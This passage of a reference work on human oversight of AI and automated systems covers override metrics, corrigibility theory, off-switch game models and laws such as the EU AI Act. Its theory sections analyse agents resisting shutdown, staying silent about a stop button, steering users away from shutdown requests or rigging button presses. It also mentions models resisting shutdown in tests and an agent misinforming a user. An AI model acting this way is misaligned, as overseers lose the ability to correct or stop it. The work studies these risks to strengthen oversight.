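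Gaube and colleagues point out that overrides can also introduce bias. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk score. The judges had the authority to override these recommendations, and a count of their overrides would have made this look like active oversight.

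Judges, like the screeners, know things that the algorithm doesn't, so extra information can't fully explain the difference between the studies. More likely, the results differ because the overseers faced different tasks. Noticing that a machine has broken down may be easier than improving on one that works, because a broken machine produces answers that clash with the rest of the file. If so, the finance manager should reject a payment when she has specific evidence against it, such as the supplier denying by phone that it changed its account. A vague feeling that the agent is wrong is a weaker reason.

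### Why an override rate can't measure oversight

Imagine two managers who each oversee 1,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and who each reject 20.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Frauds stopped | 15 | 1 |
| Legitimate payments rejected | 5 | 19 |
| Frauds let through | 5 | 19 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

Two managers have the same override rate, but one stops 75% of the frauds and the other stops 5%. To tell them apart, the firm needs to know what share of the frauds each manager stopped and what share of each manager's rejections were correct.

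The firm can investigate whether the rejected payments were legitimate, but the missed frauds are among 980 payments that nobody questioned. If the firm checks 100 of the first manager's 980 at random, it has about a 58% chance of finding none of her five missed frauds.

Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. If a manager rejected 3% of payments in January and 1% in June, the agent may have improved, or she may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs that an overseer may be losing attention: her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, she spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, or she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has an innocent explanation, since people get faster with practice, so a firm should treat it as a reason to check.

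Planted errors provide a more direct check because the firm knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call them "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses some should get a break, a different task or more training. The firm has to plant many of them to learn much about one person. If the manager catches 14 out of 20, her observed rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

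She may also do better on the test than in her ordinary work. If 1 payment in 500 is fraudulent and the firm adds ten fakes to every 500, she sees about eleven suspicious payments instead of one. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In a laboratory search task reported by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. A firm might accept this distortion, because the fakes may also make her more alert to real fraud.

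The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought of planting. A manager who catches every changed account number may still miss forty small payments to a supplier that doesn't exist. Planted frauds also don't measure how often she stops good payments, so a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The firm could address this by adding legitimate payments that look odd.

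Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on catching fakes will learn what fakes look like.

Poor measurement can also affect the agent. If developers train it on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this feedback loop but do not claim to have observed it. The risk is a reason for developers not to treat the lack of an override as proof that an action was good.

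### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that these policies rely on an ability most people don't have, because research shows people failing to spot an algorithm's errors or overriding it badly. He thinks that promising human oversight can itself do harm, because officials can point to the overseer when critics object to a faulty or controversial system. This makes the system look safer and easier to justify without fixing it, and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the system causes.

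One reply is that weak oversight is still better than none. If an agency is going to make 1,000 decisions with an algorithm that makes 20 harmful mistakes per 1,000, an overseer who catches 30% of them reduces the number to 14. Green's concern is that having an overseer may reassure the agency enough that it uses the algorithm more. If it makes 2,000 decisions instead, 28 harmful mistakes get through, compared with 20 for 1,000 decisions without oversight. At this catch rate, oversight increases total harm if it leads the agency to use the algorithm more than about 1.43 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7). Whether agencies respond this way is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between agencies.

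The Allegheny study challenges Green more directly, because its screeners did notice many of the wrong scores. It doesn't refute him, but it suggests that his pessimism shouldn't apply equally to every job. His own proposal allows for this. He wants governments to replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

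Allegheny County could have submitted evidence about its screeners, while an agency with only a job description would have to run a test. Public review is slow, though, and an agency could test its overseers under easier conditions than they will face at work. Green's proposal is also meant for governments, and a private firm that buys an invoice agent has no comparable public body to persuade. The firm could still follow the first step and test its manager with planted errors before it lets the agent pay anyone.

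A human overseer can also end up taking the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure, even when the operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

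The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Uber's design had delayed hard braking, but in 2019 a prosecutor decided that the company was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. However, she had been looking at her phone, and an attentive operator might have prevented the crash. Even if Vasquez was at fault, Elish's argument is a reason to keep looking for other causes. It doesn't justify removing all responsibility from overseers, who would then have less reason to intervene.

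### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight often fails, but unlike Green, they focus on improving it. They sort their remedies into six categories.

| Category | What it could mean at the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The manager records her own view of a payment before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent groups related payments for review, and software checks the arithmetic |
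| Behavioural monitoring | The firm plants errors and watches for hurried reviews |
| Training and exercises | She processes some invoices without the agent every month |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and shares long sessions with a colleague |
| Role design | Nobody who gains from a payment oversees it, and no target rewards speed |

They recommend using several remedies together, because many of them, such as breaks and audits, still work when the overseer's judgement is failing. They argue for these remedies without testing them, and ask other researchers to evaluate them. Some of the ideas are new, including a check on whether the agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires.

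Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI and made some of them decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. Those who had to do one of these things followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, which will make it hard to get people to use them.

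Some evidence supports having overseers occasionally work without the automation. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy found that people who took over an automated task for ten minutes were better at spotting the automation's failures once it resumed. That experiment measured attention within a single session, so it can't show that monthly practice preserves a skill. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code's classifier is strong evidence for automated checks, but the software in that experiment replaced the approver instead of helping her.

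The evidence for changing roles and incentives is weaker, even though these remedies most directly address overseers' doubts about their authority and their fear of stopping a system when they shouldn't. Gaube and colleagues tested their template for documenting who oversees what on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They examined whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced errors. In the hiring case, it revealed that the organisation had named two overseers, each of whom could assume that the other would step in.

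## When would an AI system itself tell its overseer about the override?

A firm can appoint and train an overseer but forget to tell her about the stop button. The invoice agent sends her messages every day, so it could easily add, "You can stop me at any time in the bank's portal." Whether it would do so without instructions depends on its goal. Researchers have mostly studied whether an AI system would accept being switched off, but their models also help show when it would have a reason to tell its overseer about the stop button.

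### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper lists four minimum requirements for corrigibility.

| Requirement | At the invoice firm | Must the agent mention the stop button? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | The agent stops when the manager presses the button | No, because she has to make the attempt first |
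| Not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers | It doesn't claim that nobody can stop it | Not unless its silence would mislead her |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage | It reports that the button has stopped working | Only if the button breaks |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down | Any second agent it creates also obeys the button | Arguably, if ignorance counts as inability |

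An agent could meet all four requirements, at least on a narrow reading, without the manager ever learning about the button. Accepting shutdown means that the agent would stop if somebody pressed the button, which can be true even if nobody ever does.

The third requirement comes closest to a duty to inform, but the manager may not hear about the button until it breaks. The fourth helps only if an overseer who doesn't know about an override counts as unable to use it. Even then, the requirement is to "preserve" an ability the programmers already have, and the manager may never have had it.

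The ban on deception doesn't guarantee accurate information either. If Replit's agent didn't know that its user could recover his data, it didn't break the ban by telling him he couldn't.

Later definitions don't add a duty to inform. MIRI, where three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked, describes corrigible agents in its research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* as having no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three conditions.

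Thornley's second condition might even discourage an agent from mentioning the button. A manager who learns about the button becomes more likely to press it, so an agent trained never to influence the pressing could avoid the subject. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His version therefore permits an agent to mention the button but doesn't require it to.

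### An agent that is indifferent to the button

One way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to make it indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues analyse a method that gives the agent a bonus when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps working. The designers set the bonus so that the agent also expects 100 if it is shut down, so it has nothing to gain by blocking the button.

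The agent also gains nothing by mentioning the button. If writing a message loses the agent 0.01 points of work, it expects 99.99 points with the message and 100 without, whether or not the manager presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any points, however few, to change the probability of a press. It therefore won't give up points to inform the manager or to keep her ignorant. If sending the message loses it no points, the agent has no preference about whether to send it.

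The same indifference makes the agent careless about keeping the override working. In an example from the paper, an agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose by leaving them running.

Such an agent might also mention the button for a bad reason. It chooses actions by considering only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent values this plan at 10. By the same reasoning, it would gain from telling a manager about the button if she would press it only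 after bad results, and from keeping her ignorant if she would press it only after good ones.

### The off-switch game

An agent has more reason to accept an off switch if it thinks a human might know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can switch it off or let it go ahead.

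Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for an informed, rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

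Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The human doesn't have to force the robot to leave the switch alone, because a human with a working switch helps the robot achieve its own aims.

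### An overseer who may not know about the switch

The original game assumes that the human knows about the switch. The following extension, which is this reference's own, drops that assumption. Let k be the probability that she knows. If she doesn't, she lets every action proceed, so waiting for her is worth only 2:

Value of waiting = 6k + 2(1 − k) = 2 + 4k

If the robot tells her about the switch before it waits, the value rises to 6:

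Value of telling her = 6 − (2 + 4k) = 4(1 − k)

If nobody has told the overseer about the override, the probability k that she knows about it is 0. Waiting is then worth no more to the robot than acting at once, and telling her is worth 4. Telling her is worth 0.8 when k is 0.8, and nothing when she certainly knows already. A robot of this kind therefore has a reason to volunteer the information, not just to answer honestly when asked.

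This fits the original paper's remark that the robot gains nothing by waiting if the human's choice has nothing to do with whether the action is good, because the choice then carries no information about the action. A human who has never heard of the switch won't press it whether the action is good or bad, so her failure to press it doesn't mean she approves.

The formula applies to an overrider. If the robot instead needed an explicit yes and an uninformed human never replied, her silence would block good actions as well as harmful ones, so waiting would be worth only 6k and telling her would be worth 6(1 − k). Her ignorance would cause a larger loss, all of it from lost work, since no harmful actions would get through.

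The robot has to estimate k, the probability that the human already knows about the switch, and its estimate can be wrong. Suppose that interrupting her to explain the switch lowers the payoff by 0.5. A robot that puts k at 0.95 calculates that telling her is worth only 0.2, so it says nothing. If only half of the people in her position know about the switch, telling her would have been worth 2. The robot can easily make this mistake if its designers assume that everyone reads the manual.

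### An overseer who makes mistakes

An informed human can also choose wrongly. If she does so with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting for her is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Combining it with the chance that she knows about the switch gives:

Value of telling her = (1 − k)(4 − 10e)

If e is above 0.4, the value is negative, so a robot whose only aim is to help her has a reason not to mention the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in at least one case. When a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

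Few people would object to hiding the switch from a toddler. But the robot also decides who counts as one, and it may do so from a mistaken view of its own reliability. If it thinks the action has probability p of being good, waiting for a human who knows about the switch is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is therefore better only when:

e < 1 − p

The robot tells its manager about the override only if her error rate is lower than its own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good and she errs 5% of the time, it expects to gain 0.4 by not telling her. But if the action actually has only a 60% chance of being good, not telling her lowers the expected payoff by 3.5. An overconfident robot is therefore most likely to leave her uninformed when she could help.

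Treating approvals of bad actions and refusals of good ones alike underrates an overseer who approves most actions. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A human who blocked that share of bad actions and 1% of good ones would still raise the value from 2 to about 2.5, because the bad actions she missed would have gone ahead without her. In this model, an overseer is worse than none mainly when she blocks good actions.

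Real error rates also vary with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little depends on the choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

### What the result assumes about the machine

The robot has this reason to tell the human about the override only if its goal is to benefit her. If its goal is to pay as many invoices as possible, a manager who blocks payments is an obstacle.

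The robot must also be uncertain about the goal itself, not only about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues describe a system instructed to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction", whose programmers expect to be able to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully, but it would still resist being switched off while drugging them. Similarly, an invoice agent might be unsure which suppliers to pay first but certain that paying every invoice is good. It would then have a reason to ask about the order but no reason to mention the stop button.

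A machine's uncertainty can also disappear. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses MIRI's "fully updated deference" objection to the approach behind the off-switch game. Once a machine has learned everything it thinks it can learn from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. If what it learned is wrong, they may no longer be able to correct it. In the model above, even a perfect overseer adds almost nothing as p approaches 1.

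Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. They also found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, so a designer can't solve the problem just by making the invoice agent very uncertain.

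### Making the overseer's vigilance part of the definition

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) comes closer to requiring an agent to inform its overseer. Its running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Requiring the chatbot to obey shutdown requests prevents it from ignoring them, but it can still avoid shutdown by steering the conversation so that the user never makes one.

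They therefore define a "shutdown instructable" agent by three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it shuts down properly whenever the human asks.
- It ensures vigilance, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
- It is cautious, so the human can expect to be no worse off than a neutral baseline if it stops.

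The last condition prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. For instance, if the invoice agent kept the firm's only record of who had been paid, the manager might be unable to stop it without doing the firm serious harm.

A manager who has never heard of the stop button can't ask for shutdown, so she isn't vigilant if a situation arises where she should ask. An agent that has to ensure vigilance must therefore tell her about the button, make sure somebody else has, or avoid every situation where she would need to stop it. This follows from Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance, though they don't discuss ignorance of the button separately.

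A shutdown instructable agent provably leaves the human with an expected benefit of at least zero. It can also be proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the human would do at least as well as by shutting the agent down, even if her values or behaviour changed in a way that didn't make her less vigilant. Vigilance is therefore part of her being in control.

Most of the training methods that Carey and Everitt examine don't guarantee that an AI system will tell its overseer about the override. One method, an improved form of indifference, prepares an agent to obey whether it is told to stop or to continue, and discourages it from creating other agents that won't stop. But it doesn't give the agent an incentive to inform the human properly. Carey and Everitt propose adding vigilance, obedience and caution as constraints, so that the agent pursues its task only in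 ways that satisfy all three.

The agent would need to know when the human ought to press the button, which depends on what is good for her. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers could specify exactly what is good for her, they could build an agent to pursue it, and she would have much less need for the button. They also call vigilance with probability one a strict requirement. If only 80% of managers know about the switch, the agent fails the requirement as soon as one of the others needs to press the switch.

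One alternative is an agent that shuts itself down whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to, which Carey and Everitt call "shutdown alignment". This could protect a manager who doesn't know about the button. But it doesn't put her in control, because an agent might meet this standard and still ignore her actual instructions, such as a request to stop because she had changed her mind about what she wanted.

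### When each side knows something different

Even an agent that shares the human's goals may have a reason not to consult her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original game so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In one example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely.

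| Operating system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. She expects to lose 1 on version 1.0, so she switches the assistant off, and to gain 2 on version 2.0, so she lets it run. The overall expected value is 1. This rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without consulting her and waits only when the code is modern.

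The assistant bypasses the switch because doing so gives the human a better result on average, not because it has a goal of its own, although bypassing the switch also means that she can't prevent the failed deletion on version 2.0. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. If she knows only some of it, giving her more information leads the assistant to consult her less often in some games, because the two can then coordinate in a way that was previously impossible. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can have the same effect.

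Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't infer anything from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant that could choose what to show her might have an incentive to show her less. This is troubling for anyone who relies on an agent to keep her informed, because the incentive might exist even though the agent's goals in this model are exactly the same as hers.

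All these results assume the human knows the structure of the game, including the switch, and concern what she needs to know about the situation to use it. A separate message about the stop button might therefore be harmless where a message about the payment would change the best strategy, but this is untested in the theory.

### When the agent chooses whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human who repeatedly choose at the same time. The agent either "plays" (acts alone) or "asks", while the human either trusts it or oversees it.

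| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can let it go ahead, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can intervene only if the agent asks, so the agent controls whether the human has an override. They deliberately give the human no override when the agent doesn't ask, to model settings in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

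Overman and Bayati prove two results about when this is safe. First, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, doing so can't make the human worse off. This result requires that asking is a burden. It also requires a shared score that changes by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing strategy. Second, if both receive the same reward, with penalties for interaction and safety violations, there is a safe pair of strategies that uses as little oversight as possible. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, and don't assume they hold naturally.

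The tests used simulated tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The agent and the overseer learned to coordinate, and safety violations fell. But a language model played the human, so the tests can't show what a person would learn to do.

The table also suggests that if the overseer doesn't know she can oversee, she trusts every time, so the agent gets the same result whether it plays or asks. If asking lowers the agent's payoff, it will learn to stop asking, and she loses the requests that might have taught her about her power. A designer could prevent this by making sure she knows about it before the agent starts learning.

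### An agent that does better by staying silent

The main challenge to relying on an agent to tell its overseer about the override is a theorem in Thornley's paper. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. In Thorstad's account of the result, the agent will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

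Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its stop button. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 20% chance that someone presses it, so the agent's expected score is 80. Interfering with the button reduces that chance to 5% and raises the expected score to 95, so the agent interferes.

The theorem doesn't address disclosure, but the same comparison applies. If the manager doesn't know about the button, the chance of a press is close to zero and the agent's expected value is about 100. If the agent tells her, the chance rises to 20% and its expected value falls to 80. The agent can avoid shutdown by saying nothing, without lying or damaging anything, and its silence would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary omission.

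This is consistent with the off-switch game. In Thornley's setting, as Thorstad describes it, how likely the button is to be pressed depends only on what the agent does to the button. In the off-switch game, the human is more likely to press the button when the robot's action is bad, so a robot that shares her goals has a reason to leave her free to press it. The crucial difference is whether the agent regards a press as useful information or as the loss of everything it was working towards.

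Thorstad doubts that the theorem applies so widely. He distinguishes between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, and an agent could have similar preferences. It might also value human welfare or people's preferences enough to accept shutdown. Thorstad is right that one can't infer resistance from an agent's having goals without further assumptions about what it values. But an overseer usually can't check those values, and a preference for obeying a request to stop doesn't give the agent a reason to invite one.

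Thornley's theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Designers could try to break that assumption by penalizing the agent for interfering or for keeping its overseer uninformed. Soares and colleagues object to such penalties because an agent with a reason to deceive will look for ways to deceive that the penalty doesn't cover. If the agent were penalized for failing to "notify the overseer of the stop button", it could put the notice at the bottom of a 60-page report.

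Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers the existing evidence too limited to support broad conclusions about future systems.

### Should an overseer rely on the system to tell her?

An overseer shouldn't depend on the AI system to tell her about the override. The system has a reason to tell her if it has the right goal, is uncertain about the right things, and correctly estimates what she knows and how well she would judge. She needs the override most when one of these has gone wrong, and the same fault may keep the system from telling her. If she relied on the system for this information, part of her epistemic access, one of the four conditions of effective oversight, would depend on the system she is supposed to check.

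Suppose 1,000 firms each have one manager overseeing an invoice agent, and the agent is faulty at 20 of them. The sound agents tell 99% of their managers about the stop button, and the faulty ones tell 40%. If surveyed, about 98% of all managers would say they had heard of the button, but only 8 of the 20 who needed it would have.

Today's agents don't calculate like the robots in these models. They are language models that mostly follow instructions, so the firm can tell its agent to mention the button in every message. This is sensible and will probably work most of the time. But if the firm already knows what the message should say, it can display those words permanently on the manager's screen, where they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

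An agent that is trying to help a competent overseer who doesn't know about the override has a clear reason to tell her, so the models don't justify assuming that agents will hide their overrides. She can treat what the agent says as a useful extra source of information, especially when it volunteers an override she didn't know about. She should be more careful if it says that no override exists or that she doesn't need one.

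Better training may eventually make such checks less necessary. Perez, whose project reviewed about 130 sources on stopping and overseeing AI, finds real progress on the problem of systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution. For now, the firm should teach the manager about the stop button before switching the agent on.

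## What does the law require overseers to be told and able to do?

Several laws and bills clearly require companies to build an override, but their requirements to tell the overseer about it are vague or missing. A firm that never teaches its finance manager about an agent's stop button may therefore be careless without breaking any law.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the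 rules don't cover the finance manager, but they would cover a recruiter at the same firm who oversees an agent that screens job applicants.

In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Omnibus, that postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Three articles of the Act matter most to the overseer. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must describe the human oversight measures, including any technical tools that help people interpret the system's output.

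Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

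Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act mostly relies on overrides, but it has one approval gate. When a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.)

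### Does the recruiter have to know about the stop control?

The duty to tell the overseer the stop button's location has to be inferred by reading these articles together, because none of them states it explicitly.

| What she has to know | Where the Act deals with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| That the control exists | Articles 13 and 14(4)(d)–(e) | The instructions go to her employer, who may not pass them on |
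| How to use it | Articles 13 and 26 | Article 26 doesn't set out what the training must contain |
| When to use it | Article 14(4)(a)–(c) | The Act sets no threshold for intervening |
| Whether she may use it | Article 26 | Her employer must give her authority, but no article requires a written statement of it |

A provider could read Article 14 narrowly and argue that it has enabled a recruiter to stop the agent once the stop button works and the instructions describe it. The article governs how the provider supplies the system, and a provider can't teach a recruiter it will never meet.

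The broader reading is more convincing. An overseer isn't able to press a button she doesn't know about, and such a button doesn't serve Article 14's aim of reducing risk. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, also supports this reading. It calls for mechanisms that inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals don't themselves create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

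Even on the narrow reading, the recruiter's employer would struggle to defend not telling her how to stop the agent, because someone who doesn't know that hardly has the "necessary" training to oversee it. So the Act very probably requires that she know about the stop control, but it divides responsibility between the provider, who writes the instructions, and the employer, who trains her. If she never learns about the control, each can blame the other. Courts haven't settled the question because the duties don't apply yet.

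Agents make this division harder to manage. One company may supply the language model, another build the recruitment agent on top of it, and a third use it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between these companies, and that rules based on disclosure by the provider don't solve the problem of divided responsibility. If the model's developer changes how a running task responds to a stop command, the news has to pass through the agent's builder and the recruiter's employer before it reaches the recruiter.

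The duty to suspend a risky system has a similar weakness. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence it must rest on, or when the system may restart. The duty falls on the employer as an organisation, so a recruiter who sees the danger may not know whether she can suspend the system herself.

### Data-protection law informs the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a kind of override to people affected by a decision. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view,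 contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the bank to tell her that it makes decisions automatically, and to give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They also list rights the bank must tell her about, such as access to her data and correction of errors. The right to human intervention isn't on that list, so a bank could follow the list exactly and leave her unaware that she can ask for a person to intervene.

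An organisation would have a weak case if it argued that it need not tell people about their right to human intervention under the GDPR. Article 12 requires organisations to make it easier for people to exercise their rights, including those under Article 22, and Recital 71 mentions "specific information" as one of the safeguards. But the list of what organisations must tell people does not include the right to human intervention, although legislators could have added it.

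The GDPR also affects the bank's own staff, though less directly. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the software proposes. The bank has a reason to tell the clerk that she can disagree, but the GDPR doesn't specify what she must be told.

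### Aviation law requires the manual to describe the system

American aviation law sets the clearest duty to inform overseers. Federal certification rules already required an override before the 737 MAX accidents. If an automatic flight-control system fails, pilots must be able to initially counteract the failure, without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way.

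In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a large airliner to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew. The manufacturer must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted. The FAA must ensure that the flight manuals describe how the system works and what the crew should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

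The new law covers systems like MCAS, so it would have required the MAX's manual to describe MCAS and give a procedure for stopping it. Manufacturers can't decide for themselves whether pilots need to know about such a system. Because the manual must include both the description and the procedure, a crew can learn what a failure looks like as well as which switch to use. The law can't ensure that pilots read the manual or remember it under stress. In 2022, Congress also required that MAX aircraft eventually be fitted with a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, such as the false one that shook the column on both Lion Air flights.

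### Weapons operators need clear procedures

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive is internal policy, not a statute, and it binds the department and its forces. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive comes close to joining the duty to provide a control with the duty to explain it. The interface of an autonomous weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Because a procedure for deactivating a weapon is of little use without a means of doing so, the directive in effect requires both. The armed services must also maintain training and doctrine so that operators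 and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do.

Stopping a particular attack is different from switching a weapon off, and the directive has a separate category for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Not every autonomous weapon has to be in this category, but most of the others need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator. In the second case, an operator who could previously only override the weapon now has to approve what it does next.

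| Rules | Duty to build an override | Duty to tell someone | Who has to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
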